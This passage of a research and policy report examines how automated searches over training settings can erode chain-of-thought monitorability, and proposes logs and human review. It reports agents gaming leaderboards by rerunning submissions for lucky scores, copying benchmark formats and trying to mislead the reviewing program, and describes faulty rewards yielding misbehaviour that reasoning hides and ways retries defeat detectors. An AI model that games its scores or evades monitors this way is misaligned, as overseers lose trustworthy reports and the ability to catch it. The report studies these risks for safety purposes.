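The search usually strengthened regularization, even though it was optimizing for scores. The agent raised the regularization coefficient in nine of the 12 changes, and the coefficient ended higher than it began on every task. On chemistry, for example, the KL loss jumped 16-fold and the average response grew from 1,630 tokens to 2,278 with no gain in the validation score, so the agent made the penalty five times as strong.

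However, the agent used the penalty only to protect the score. Under its instructions, "Rising KL with stable rewards is acceptable", and it should raise the coefficient only if a spike in KL came with a collapse in rewards. A model trained this way may drift far in any trait that doesn't affect its rewards. The agent saw 12 measurements of things such as reward, drift, response length and memory use. None covered safety or the content of the model's reasoning, and Fang and colleagues didn't test either in the finished models.

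The validation score was sometimes a poor measure even of task performance. On general science, it rose from 62.0% to 62.2% to 64.0% over the last three stages, while the score on the hidden test questions went from 59.3% to 56.3% to 58.5%. The search therefore kept a model that did slightly worse on the test than one it already had. Fang and colleagues attribute the dip to a collapse in entropy, in which the model's responses became too uniform.

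### Effects on visible reasoning

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured how reinforcement learning affects chains of thought. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They scored monitorability as OpenAI did for Astra, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Largest gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
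|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability thus rose although nobody rewarded it. The early figures are biased upward because they use each run's best point, but they clearly differ between kinds of data. LLMZero's winning runs lasted 180 to 312 steps, so its models may have become easier to monitor too. This is less certain for its science model, because training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its monitorability on science questions and lowered it more on code.

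The effect of a search on task scores depends largely on the correlation, r, between ability and monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found that this correlation was weak and that its sign varied with the model and the subject. On mathematics, it was positive for the smaller model but not for Qwen3-4B. No single value of r would therefore predict how such a search affects written reasoning.

They also varied the maximum response length during training, which is one of the settings that LLMZero's agent changed. Raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the smaller model's average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29 but made the model slightly more accurate, so a search that selected only for accuracy would choose the longer limit. LLMZero's agent raised the limit from 6,144 to 7,168 tokens on the chemistry and music tasks, although nobody knows whether the result for a small model trained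 on mathematics carries over to them.

A *length penalty* goes further than a limit because it gives a correct answer more reward for being shorter. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes a direct test on Qwen3-4B and another small model with β fixed at 0.001. The reward for an answer was

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)),

where accuracy is 1 or 0, α is the strength of the penalty, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same question. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

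The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning cited the hint as a reason for the answer. Shorter responses explained at most about 41% of the increase in the most strongly penalized model, because responses of the same length had also become more informative.

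An earlier study found that length penalties make reasoning less faithful, but it tested for faithfulness by searching for words such as "professor". A model can mention the professor in the hint and then claim to ignore the advice, so the newer test required the reasoning to rely on the hint. The researchers also found an increase when they applied this stricter test to the earlier study's models.

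The penalty made Qwen3-4B less accurate at counting spelling errors, a loss that a search on mathematics scores would not have detected. On a long text that contained one error, the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once.

These two studies seem to conflict with the finding by Guan and colleagues that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. But Guan and colleagues compared long and short responses, while these studies changed what training rewards. In these small models, training for shorter responses made the reasoning more informative, so a search that selects for speed might improve monitorability if it adds a length penalty. It could still reduce monitorability if it chooses a model that needs to write less.

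There is less evidence on the KL penalty itself. In *Reasoning under pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) varied both KL regularization and length penalties and found no consistent effect of either on monitorability after controlling for accuracy.

Most of these results come from tests with hints, which may be falsely reassuring. Xiong and colleagues found that their more monitorable models had stronger attention to the question, which contains the hint, and weaker attention from the final answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore describe a hint accurately in its reasoning without basing its answer on that reasoning.

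### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

LLMZero's software can also write the reward function for each task, though Fang and colleagues kept these functions fixed when they compared search methods. An error in a reward function can harm visible reasoning more than a poor choice of β. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on identical prompts, rewarding one for doing the task and the other for something else. In one task, the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded the prompt's word limit. In another, the model was supposed to judge two equally good responses fairly, but the faulty reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the faulty reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed others.

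Across three base models, the versions trained on the faulty rewards misbehaved 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their chains of thought flagged only 18% of the misbehaving responses. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as many words as it allowed.

Yan and Hewitt explain this apparent deception without assuming that the models plan to mislead anyone. In their simpler account, the models mostly reason about what the prompt says, while training shapes their output to fit the reward. The result is therefore strong evidence about opacity, because the two models in each pair differed only in their reward.

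An automated search could easily make the problem worse. If an agent wrote a faulty reward function that also scored the validation questions, the search would select the settings that led models to exploit the fault most, and the models' reasoning would rarely reveal the exploit.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They gave a language model a sample of responses with their rewards, had it describe what seemed to earn a high reward, and added the description to the training prompts. The models then often stated the faulty aim openly, and one wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

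### Searching for safer models

An agent can also search for traits that a task score doesn't measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported work from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Deception here meant stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, which is much narrower than scheming.

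Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise a combined score. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score),

so a model that improves from 0.50 to 0.75 closes half of the gap. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 40%. This matters because methods that agents had tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize.

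| Measure | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | As the target of the search | Scores rose for all ten faults |
| One hidden benchmark | To choose among the leading methods | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults |
| Petri, an automated audit by conversation | As a final test | The chosen method did better in almost every comparison |
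| Knowledge, mathematics and instruction following | To reject methods that clearly harmed ability | Every reported method passed |

The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

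The improvements were often partial. In two of the runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The claim that the methods preserved ability is also weaker than it sounds. Instruction following got worse for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods passed the ability check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

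Still, the experiment is good evidence that developers can use a search to reduce an unwanted trait they can measure, rather than leaving it to chance or to its correlation with a task score. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might do next.

### Agents that chase the score

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only a lucky rerun reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

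Arcadia Impact, a research organization, described less orderly runs the same month. It gave teams of four to six Claude agents an alignment task and let them work for about 16 hours. The agents made a couple of hundred submissions per run. Software scored each submission on data the agents couldn't see and posted the score on a leaderboard.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and that another had ignored the practice test and optimized the hidden score directly. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations to exploit the noise.

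Arcadia found these episodes by copying an agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The method works only if agents answer candidly, which they did in these cases.

In another run, the agents had to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers and write a blog post about it. A language model graded the post. The agents soon worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, which had barely changed after about 150 submissions. Arcadia told them to do real research instead, but they prioritized their original instruction to maximize the score.

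When Arcadia repeated this task, the researcher also wrongly dismissed the whole run as worthless. One agent had restarted with a fresh context and begun to collect data from an online forum, although it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place. People had thus overrated one run and underrated another. Arcadia suspects that researchers who ask an AI to analyse the logs will have it look for what they expect to find.

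In its most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. Their first attempts already got the top score, so the score was useless as a target. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and solved the problem properly. They did much the same when Arcadia repeated the run. But their descriptions of the work became so full of private jargon that people struggled to verify it.

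Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem by having each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any results. One program compared the paper with the code, another checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the evaluator scored only work that passed both checks. These precautions may explain some of the difference in cheating, though the tasks also differed, and Arcadia's were often harder to score.

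### A safety measure as a target or as a check

Both groups hid some data from their agents. Arcadia's agents saw their score on the hidden data after every submission, so they could optimize that score without reading the questions, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents never saw their score on the hidden benchmark. Hiding the data prevents memorization, but a measure remains an independent check only if its results don't influence which models the search keeps.

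Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are flawed. A detector passes every sound model and catches a flawed one 90% of the time, and its misses are random and independent from run to run.

| Use of the detector | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Flawed share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per model | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Up to 20 runs per model, keeping any pass | 88 | 900 | 8.9% |
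| As above, then one run of a second detector kept back as a check | 9 | 900 | 1.0% |

In the second row, the agent resubmits every model that fails. A flawed model has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of escaping detection at least once in 20 runs, so the flawed share returns almost to its original 10%. A second, equally fallible detector restores the protection if its errors are independent and the agent can't retry.

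Rerunning a detector does not reveal errors that it repeats each time. Suppose that it always misses the same ten of 100 flawed models, and that an agent retrains the other 90 until they pass. If four-fifths of those 90 really improve and the rest learn only to evade the detector, 28 flawed models will pass on every run.

Suppose further training introduces the flaw into a tenth of the sound models each round. If the detector and the agent handle these models as they did the first 100, 28% of the newly flawed models stay flawed and pass. After ten such rounds, about 27% of the models are flawed but all 1,000 pass, because the flaws the detector missed have accumulated while those it detected were removed.

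A check withheld from the search reveals this only if its blind spots differ from those of the scores used in the search. Petri's audits help because they share no scenarios or formats with the benchmarks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged these audits, so any behaviour it consistently misjudges could have gone unnoticed for all ten faults.

Two runs show why such a check is worth having. In both, Chen and colleagues told agents to propose only unusual methods, and the resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the target benchmarks. On Petri, however, the unusual method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one and the unusual method for flattery did worse, differences that the benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

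In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would raise the Petri alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets and raised the score to 65%. The released model scores 72% after Anthropic's full training. The search rejected data that made the model more aware of being tested, which removed one way to score well without behaving better. But the 65% is the best of many attempts on the same audit, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results and needs confirmation by another measure.

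A check can also gradually become a target. A developer who rejects a model that fails the check, adjusts the search and tries again until a model passes is doing what the agent in the second row of the table did. Choosing once among a few leading methods, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark, leaves the check mostly independent of the search, but hundreds of attempts may remove nearly all of that independence.

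*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simple simulation of repeated selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a score on an alignment test. Models with better scores leave more copies. When the scores were uncorrelated with true value, harmful beliefs that scored well rose from an expected 25% of all beliefs to about 35%. When the correlation was perfect, no harmful beliefs that scored well remained.

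In another version, a group of deceptive beliefs made up a tenth of the starting pool, and about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Part of that increase arises because the final figure also counts harmful beliefs from outside the group. The simulation assumes that models spread by copying and selection, so it is weak evidence of how often real training produces deception. Eicher found that deception in the simulation fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the tests adapted, the evaluators improved and new beliefs kept entering the population.

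## Which settings to log and which changes a person should review

Developers can't test for opacity or scheming in every candidate a search generates, but they can easily record every candidate's settings and hold back a few kinds of change until a person has reviewed them. European law already requires companies to document some of these settings, and researchers have proposed that companies report more. Nearly all of these requirements and proposals concern finished or nearly finished models, whereas a search selects among candidates much earlier.

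### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's architecture and number of parameters. They must also describe the training process, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimize. According to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, they must keep these documents up to date and give them on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models.

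The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* recommends only about 20 words on the architecture, 100 on the model's design, 400 on the training process and 200 on why the developer made its main choices. Its sample description of training names the optimizer and the loss but gives no learning rate or weight decay. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. A developer who used all 200 words to explain the kept changes would have about ten words for each and none for the other 680 or so.

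The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that companies that follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report that describes the model's architecture and training in general terms and how they differ from those of the company's other models. The report also covers any use of the model to develop other models, and the company's plans to use AI to improve it over the next six months.

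The Code's examples of what to report include a novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that people find less legible. These two examples closely fit the cases of looped models and Astra. Signatories must also update the report if more post-training or more computation per answer materially changes the model. Raising the number of loops in a finished model, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did with Ouro, could therefore require an update. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before putting the changed model on the market.

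Signatories must keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years after release. That would help someone trace a trait back to a setting, but only for the configuration the search selected. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Autoresearch runs entirely on such models, so the Act covers its results only if they end up in a product.

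The public learns less than the regulator. Signatories publish only a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The Act doesn't list architecture or training settings among the required contents.

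### Proposals that reach further back

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier, including prototypes and models they never release. Companies would publish the greatest depth among the models in real use and the depth of typical ones. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a design is easier to abandon early in its development.

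The models in an automated search would usually be far too weak to meet this threshold. If a search adopted looped layers in a 12-layer model, the company's figures would not include the loop until someone had scaled the design up.

Redwood also suggests comparing a change's effect on a model's abilities without written reasoning to its effect on the model's abilities overall. This would help in the Astra case, where better pretraining and looping could each explain the fall in monitorability. A change that mostly improves unwritten reasoning deserves more suspicion than one that improves both kinds of ability in the usual proportion, which looks like ordinary progress.

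*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* rates 21 possible disclosures on five criteria, each from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings that bear on training settings, with access to the chain of thought for comparison:

| Disclosure | How informative | How easily outsiders can verify it | How likely companies are to agree | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the chain of thought | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
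| Architecture | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning environments | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Training meant to improve monitorability | 4 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The paper rates training settings as informative but hard to verify and commercially sensitive, so it mostly recommends disclosing results, such as how legible a model's reasoning is and how many harmful actions a monitor misses. It makes an exception for architecture, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought it no longer needs. Two people assigned the ratings by judgement, without defining the scores between 1 and 5, so small differences mean little.

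An audit in the same paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fully disclose how much a monitor benefits from access to the chain of thought, but only partly disclose the other four recommended items.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers advice that applies more directly to a search. Its January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (the same title as the 2025 position paper), recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability tools provide similar insight. It also recommends that developers use monitorability scores to guide their choices. They might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

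The brief recommends such architectures only if all else is equal, which is rarely the case in an automated search. The loop keeps a change because it improves the score, so a preference that applies only between otherwise equal options would almost never block a change. To have any effect, the preference has to become a limit on the search or part of the score.

That would have a drawback, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo call a "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* and weigh against the benefit to society. The size of the tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or governments have to step in. The tax can be small compared with total progress and still too large for one competitor to accept alone, as with looping in Parameter Golf.

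None of these proposals deals with how much of the work AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of that. They define the *oversight gap* as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Three of their measures suit automated search:

- a list of the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none
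- a survey, perhaps at the sign-off for each large training run, of what AI contributed to the decision and who checked it
- the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it

Yi Tay stopped reading fixes before restarting training jobs with them, which shows why the list would be useful. A company with a list would have to decide whether an agent may change a training run without approval, instead of finding out later that its researchers had stopped reviewing the changes. The defect measure would take the most work, because companies would have to track which parts of their code and analyses came from AI.

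### A log for an automated search

The table lists suggested information for a developer to log for each setting and changes that should wait for a person's review. The evidence column is about opacity, except where it mentions scheming.

| Setting | What to record | Possible shift | Strength of evidence | What should wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and loops | Number of layers, passes through each, opaque serial depth and the definition used | More reasoning before the model writes anything | Moderate: extra loops made Ouro less monitorable on three of eight question types. For scheming, theory only | The first loop, or a depth more than 25% above the last reviewed configuration |
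| Hidden memory or recurrence | Anything other than text that passes between tokens, agents or conversations, and how long it lasts | Hidden reasoning that grows with the length of the answer | Strong that it allows this, mixed on whether people can still follow the model | Any introduction or extension |
| Parameter sharing | Which layers share weights, and the number of stored parameters | An advantage for goals that take little space to store | For scheming, theory only. No direct evidence on opacity | Nothing, unless layers also run more times |
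| Weight decay and KL penalty | Values at every stage, the weights affected, and the earlier model that the KL penalty refers to | A different solution with the same score, or drift away from readable reasoning | Strong for weight decay in toy networks. No consistent effect of KL on monitorability | Removing the KL penalty or changing the model it refers to |
| Length penalty | Strength, maximum response length and average length of reasoning | More informative or less informative reasoning | Mixed, and mostly from small models | Adding or strengthening one in a model that people monitor through its reasoning |
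| Optimizer | Type, learning rate, batch size, starting weights and seed | A different internal solution | Strong in toy networks, lacking for large language models | Nothing |
| Search score | Formula, test data and every edit to either | More of any trait that correlates with the score, or behaviour that exploits a flaw in it | Strong for faulty rewards in post-training | Any edit, including one by the agent |
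| Number of trials and rejected trials | Settings, seed and score of every trial, including failed and repeated ones | A larger shift in correlated traits, and more lucky winners | Strong for lucky winners. The shift depends on an unknown correlation | Scaling up the winner |

The 25% limit on depth is a judgement. It roughly matches what Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary scaling to add in a year. The rule for hidden memory is stricter because even a small amount can remove the bound on how long a model reasons without writing text. Hidden memory is also easy to add, as the full-bandwidth transformer's feedback shows.

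A person should review any removal of the KL penalty, but not every change to its coefficient. A small coefficient can greatly magnify a slight advantage for unreadable reasoning, but nobody has consistently found such an advantage. LLMZero's agent changed the coefficient so often that reviewing every change would stop the search at nearly every stage. Removing the penalty is rarer, and it takes away all of the penalty's pressure to stay close to the reference model.

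A log should also record who proposed each change and why. Parameter Golf's records, for example, don't show whether a person or an AI model came up with msisovic's loop. If an agent tends to propose designs that people find hard to follow, the pattern will show up in its proposals, including those the search rejected.

### Two changes checked against the table

In one of the changes it kept, Karpathy's agent added regularization to the value embeddings. According to the table, the log would include the strength of the regularization and the weights it applies to. The change doesn't affect depth, memory or the score, so it would not be flagged. That seems right, since nothing links this change to opacity, and Karpathy tested the kept changes on a larger model himself.

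Adding layers would come closer to the limit. In one overnight session, the agent increased the number of layers from eight to nine, which made the model 12.5% deeper. That is under the limit, and so is a tenth layer. An eleventh would make the model 37.5% deeper than the reviewed version and would have to wait for a person's review. If the log compared each version only with the one before, the agent could keep adding layers one at a time indefinitely without triggering a review.

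The first accepted version of Parameter Golf's looped layers would be flagged because it introduced a loop, although running 11 layers as 13 increased depth by only about 18%. If a reviewer approved it, the later version with 15 layer runs would pass because it is only about 15% deeper. The final standard design, with 17 layer runs, would be flagged because it is 31% deeper than the approved version. If a reviewer approved that too, tashapais's proposal to go from 17 to 19 would pass, even though 19 is 73% more than the original network's 11. A reviewer therefore needs to see the total change since the start of the search as well as the change since the last approval.

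The reviewer would probably approve all of these loops for the contest, where the models were too small to reason usefully in writing or to scheme. That approval should not extend to larger models. A company that wanted to use one of these loops in a model with a chain of thought would need a new review, because the loop could reduce how much of its reasoning the model writes down.

The language model that reviewed aazizyan's contest entry noted its loops but still labeled it clean. The table's criteria would have sent the entry to a person based on the same facts, because they give the reviewer different things to look for.

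### Limits before training or results afterwards

A rule about depth restricts what a company may train. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), Hubinger instead proposes a commitment based on results. *Neuralese* is a nickname for reasoning or communication that happens in a model's internal states instead of in words.

Hubinger thinks neuralese matters almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage. Companies' risk reports currently depend on the claim that models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. He therefore proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even after researchers try to bring out its full ability. The monitor may use whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice.

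People on both sides of the disagreement about neuralese could accept this approach. If interpretability tools make hidden reasoning safe, a company should be able to show that in the test. If they don't, the model fails, and the company has to improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the problem. Hubinger suggests starting with something weaker than a ban, such as a joint statement by the companies.

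The most detailed reply argues for also ruling out certain architectures in advance. By the time a company can run Hubinger's test, its staff have put a lot of work into the model and have strong reasons to release it. Each judgement call, such as how hard to push the model in testing, would start a dispute that favours release. Reversing the choice of architecture means repeating an expensive training run, so the company might do a little fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed. The reply adds that tests check only for misbehaviour people already have in mind, while written reasoning can also reveal things nobody thought to test for.

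Hubinger answers that it's easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence that it harms monitorability. His critic agrees that evidence helps but doubts that it will arrive in time. A new architecture might barely change how well models reason without writing at first, but make that ability grow faster with each generation. For illustration, suppose the ability grows by 30% per generation with the old architecture and by 50% with the new one. After one generation, the new design is 15% ahead, which a noisy test could miss. After three, it's 54% ahead, and by then the company may depend on the new design.

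Other commenters disagree about which rule people could enforce. One considers neuralese too vague to ban consistently and prefers Hubinger's test because it measures something. Another points out that architectures with unlimited serial depth have a precise mathematical definition, so banning them is feasible. The work on opaque serial depth supports the second view, but a numerical limit would have to specify how to calculate depth, since different methods give very different results for the same model.

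Another commenter argues that the claim in the risk reports may already be false, because models had recently caused serious incidents that monitors did not catch in time. This is an objection to relying on current monitoring, but it could also be a reason to adopt Hubinger's test soon.

The critic also claims, citing others, that neuralese may make scheming more likely, which Hubinger's test would not address. According to the theoretical argument, looped layers slightly favor scheming, but no experiment supports this. Opacity is a much stronger reason than scheming to limit architectures.

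Commitments to a depth limit and to passing Hubinger's test work best at different stages of an automated search. The search can check every candidate against a depth limit before training it, but it can't use Hubinger's test this way. The models in the search are usually too small to attempt sabotage, and an agent that retried until a candidate passed would turn the test into another score to exploit.

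A depth limit can also be exploited if it is the only safeguard. The search will keep any change that lowers the loss without raising the measured depth, including changes that add hidden computation that the measure misses, such as some kinds of hidden communication between agents. Testing the scaled-up model could detect the consequences of such a change even if the measured depth looked normal, which is a good reason to use both the limit and the test, as Hubinger's critic suggests.

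Even then, the limit should allow exceptions. A fixed ban could have ruled out DiffusionGemma, which Engels and colleagues found mostly readable despite its great apparent depth. As summarized in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Shah and Dragan would require developers to show that a move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model less monitorable. Redwood Research wants companies to publish in advance what evidence would be enough. Deciding this before training would also leave less room for the disputes that Hubinger's critic expects afterwards.

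Hubinger's critic also likes a weaker commitment, in which companies promise only to publish monitorability results, perhaps with an outside check on their methods. Companies would have less reason to game a test that they don't have to pass. The weakness of this idea is that a company can report a fall in monitorability and still release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra despite heavy criticism.

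### How many changes people can review

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each writing 1,000 tokens per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, the share people could read falls to about one in a million within four years.

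However, people can review configurations without reading every one. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes. At half an hour each, reviewing every experiment would take about 350 hours, but reviewing only the kept changes would take ten. The table would flag few or none of those 20 changes.

Reviewing the kept changes would be harder at Lermen's scale. If each of 10,000 agents ran 12 experiments an hour, as autoresearch does, and kept one change in 35, together they would keep about 3,400 changes an hour.

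| What people review | Changes per day | Reviewers needed at half an hour per change |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment | 2.9 million | 180,000 |
| Every kept change | 82,000 | 5,100 |
| One kept change in 20, picked out by rules | 4,100 | 260 |

These figures are probably too high, because agents run out of easy improvements and many would work on the same search. Even so, a company operating on this scale could review only the changes its rules pick out, and would still need a large staff to do so. It would also have to trust those rules. A program can reliably check depth or penalty strength, but it may not recognize hidden memory in code that an agent has written in an unfamiliar way.

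Reviewers also become less careful with practice. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation showing that people stop double-checking a system after it has been right several times. If one flagged change in 200 is harmful, a person who reviews 16 a day will see one every two and a half weeks and approve nearly everything in between. Frequent false alarms would make reviewers even less careful, which is another reason to flag few kinds of change. The defect measure proposed by Chan and colleagues could reveal the problem, because reviewed changes would turn out no better than unreviewed ones.

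Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who no longer do the detailed work themselves may gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Someone who has never tuned a learning rate by hand may not notice that an agent has chosen a strange one. But agents leave far more complete records than people do, and other AI systems can help search those records.

### Trade secrets

A full log of a search would be valuable to competitors because it would show them which changes worked and which failed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* quotes Anthropic as saying that information about architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". The company says it would still generally try to share such information with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to their risk assessment.

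This objection applies only to publishing a log. OpenAI could privately check its own records for settings that might explain Astra's lower monitorability. Outsiders don't need the full log to check the most important changes. A company could publish a model's relative depth without revealing its design, because looped and separate layers can produce the same depth. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't tell from the figure whether the model has loops.

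Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report more sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Those totals would show whether AI is making more of the decisions about training, but they wouldn't help anyone trace a particular model's behaviour to a particular setting.

### Settings that matter only in combination

The table treats settings one at a time, but some effects depend on a combination of settings. In the experiments on modular addition, widening a network could switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm, depending on the attention rate, so a reviewer who looked only at width would have no reason to expect the switch. In the grokking study, a network's distance from the boundary depended, over much of the range, on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Doubling one and halving the other would leave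 that distance unchanged, while halving both would cut the product to a quarter.

A program can directly log any measure that combines several settings, such as opaque serial depth. If researchers don't know which combinations matter, there are soon too many to check. For example, Karpathy's 20 kept changes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Nobody will review 1,140 groups, so a person should review the whole set of changes before a company uses it to train a large model, because changes are hard to drop after that. The reviewer might still miss a harmful combination, but would at least notice when several changes push in the same direction, such as an added loop, a weaker KL penalty and a new reward for short answers. An agent could have introduced these changes weeks apart, in separate searches.

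### Changes whose effect nobody has measured

A log of settings shows that weight decay went up, but not how this affected the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes measures of poor monitorability from measures of its possible causes, and a log of settings covers only possible causes. The log is most useful after another measurement has shown a shift in monitorability. Investigators could then start with the changed settings for which the table gives the strongest evidence.

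Logs of rejected trials can also be used to estimate r, the correlation between the score and an unmeasured trait. The kept trials alone are a poor sample because there are few of them and they all have good scores. If r is 0.2, a researcher needs about 194 randomly chosen trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Karpathy's search ran more than 194 trials. With the settings and seeds on record, someone could retrain 194 of the models in about 16 hours on one GPU and measure the trait in each.

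That takes little enough compute for a company to do it after every large search, but it works only for traits that small models have. A researcher could measure how large a model's circuits are, as Gao and colleagues did, or how well the model solves simple problems without writing out its reasoning. To study chain-of-thought monitorability and scheming, the 194 trials would have to use much larger models, and the log would mainly help a developer choose which few to train.
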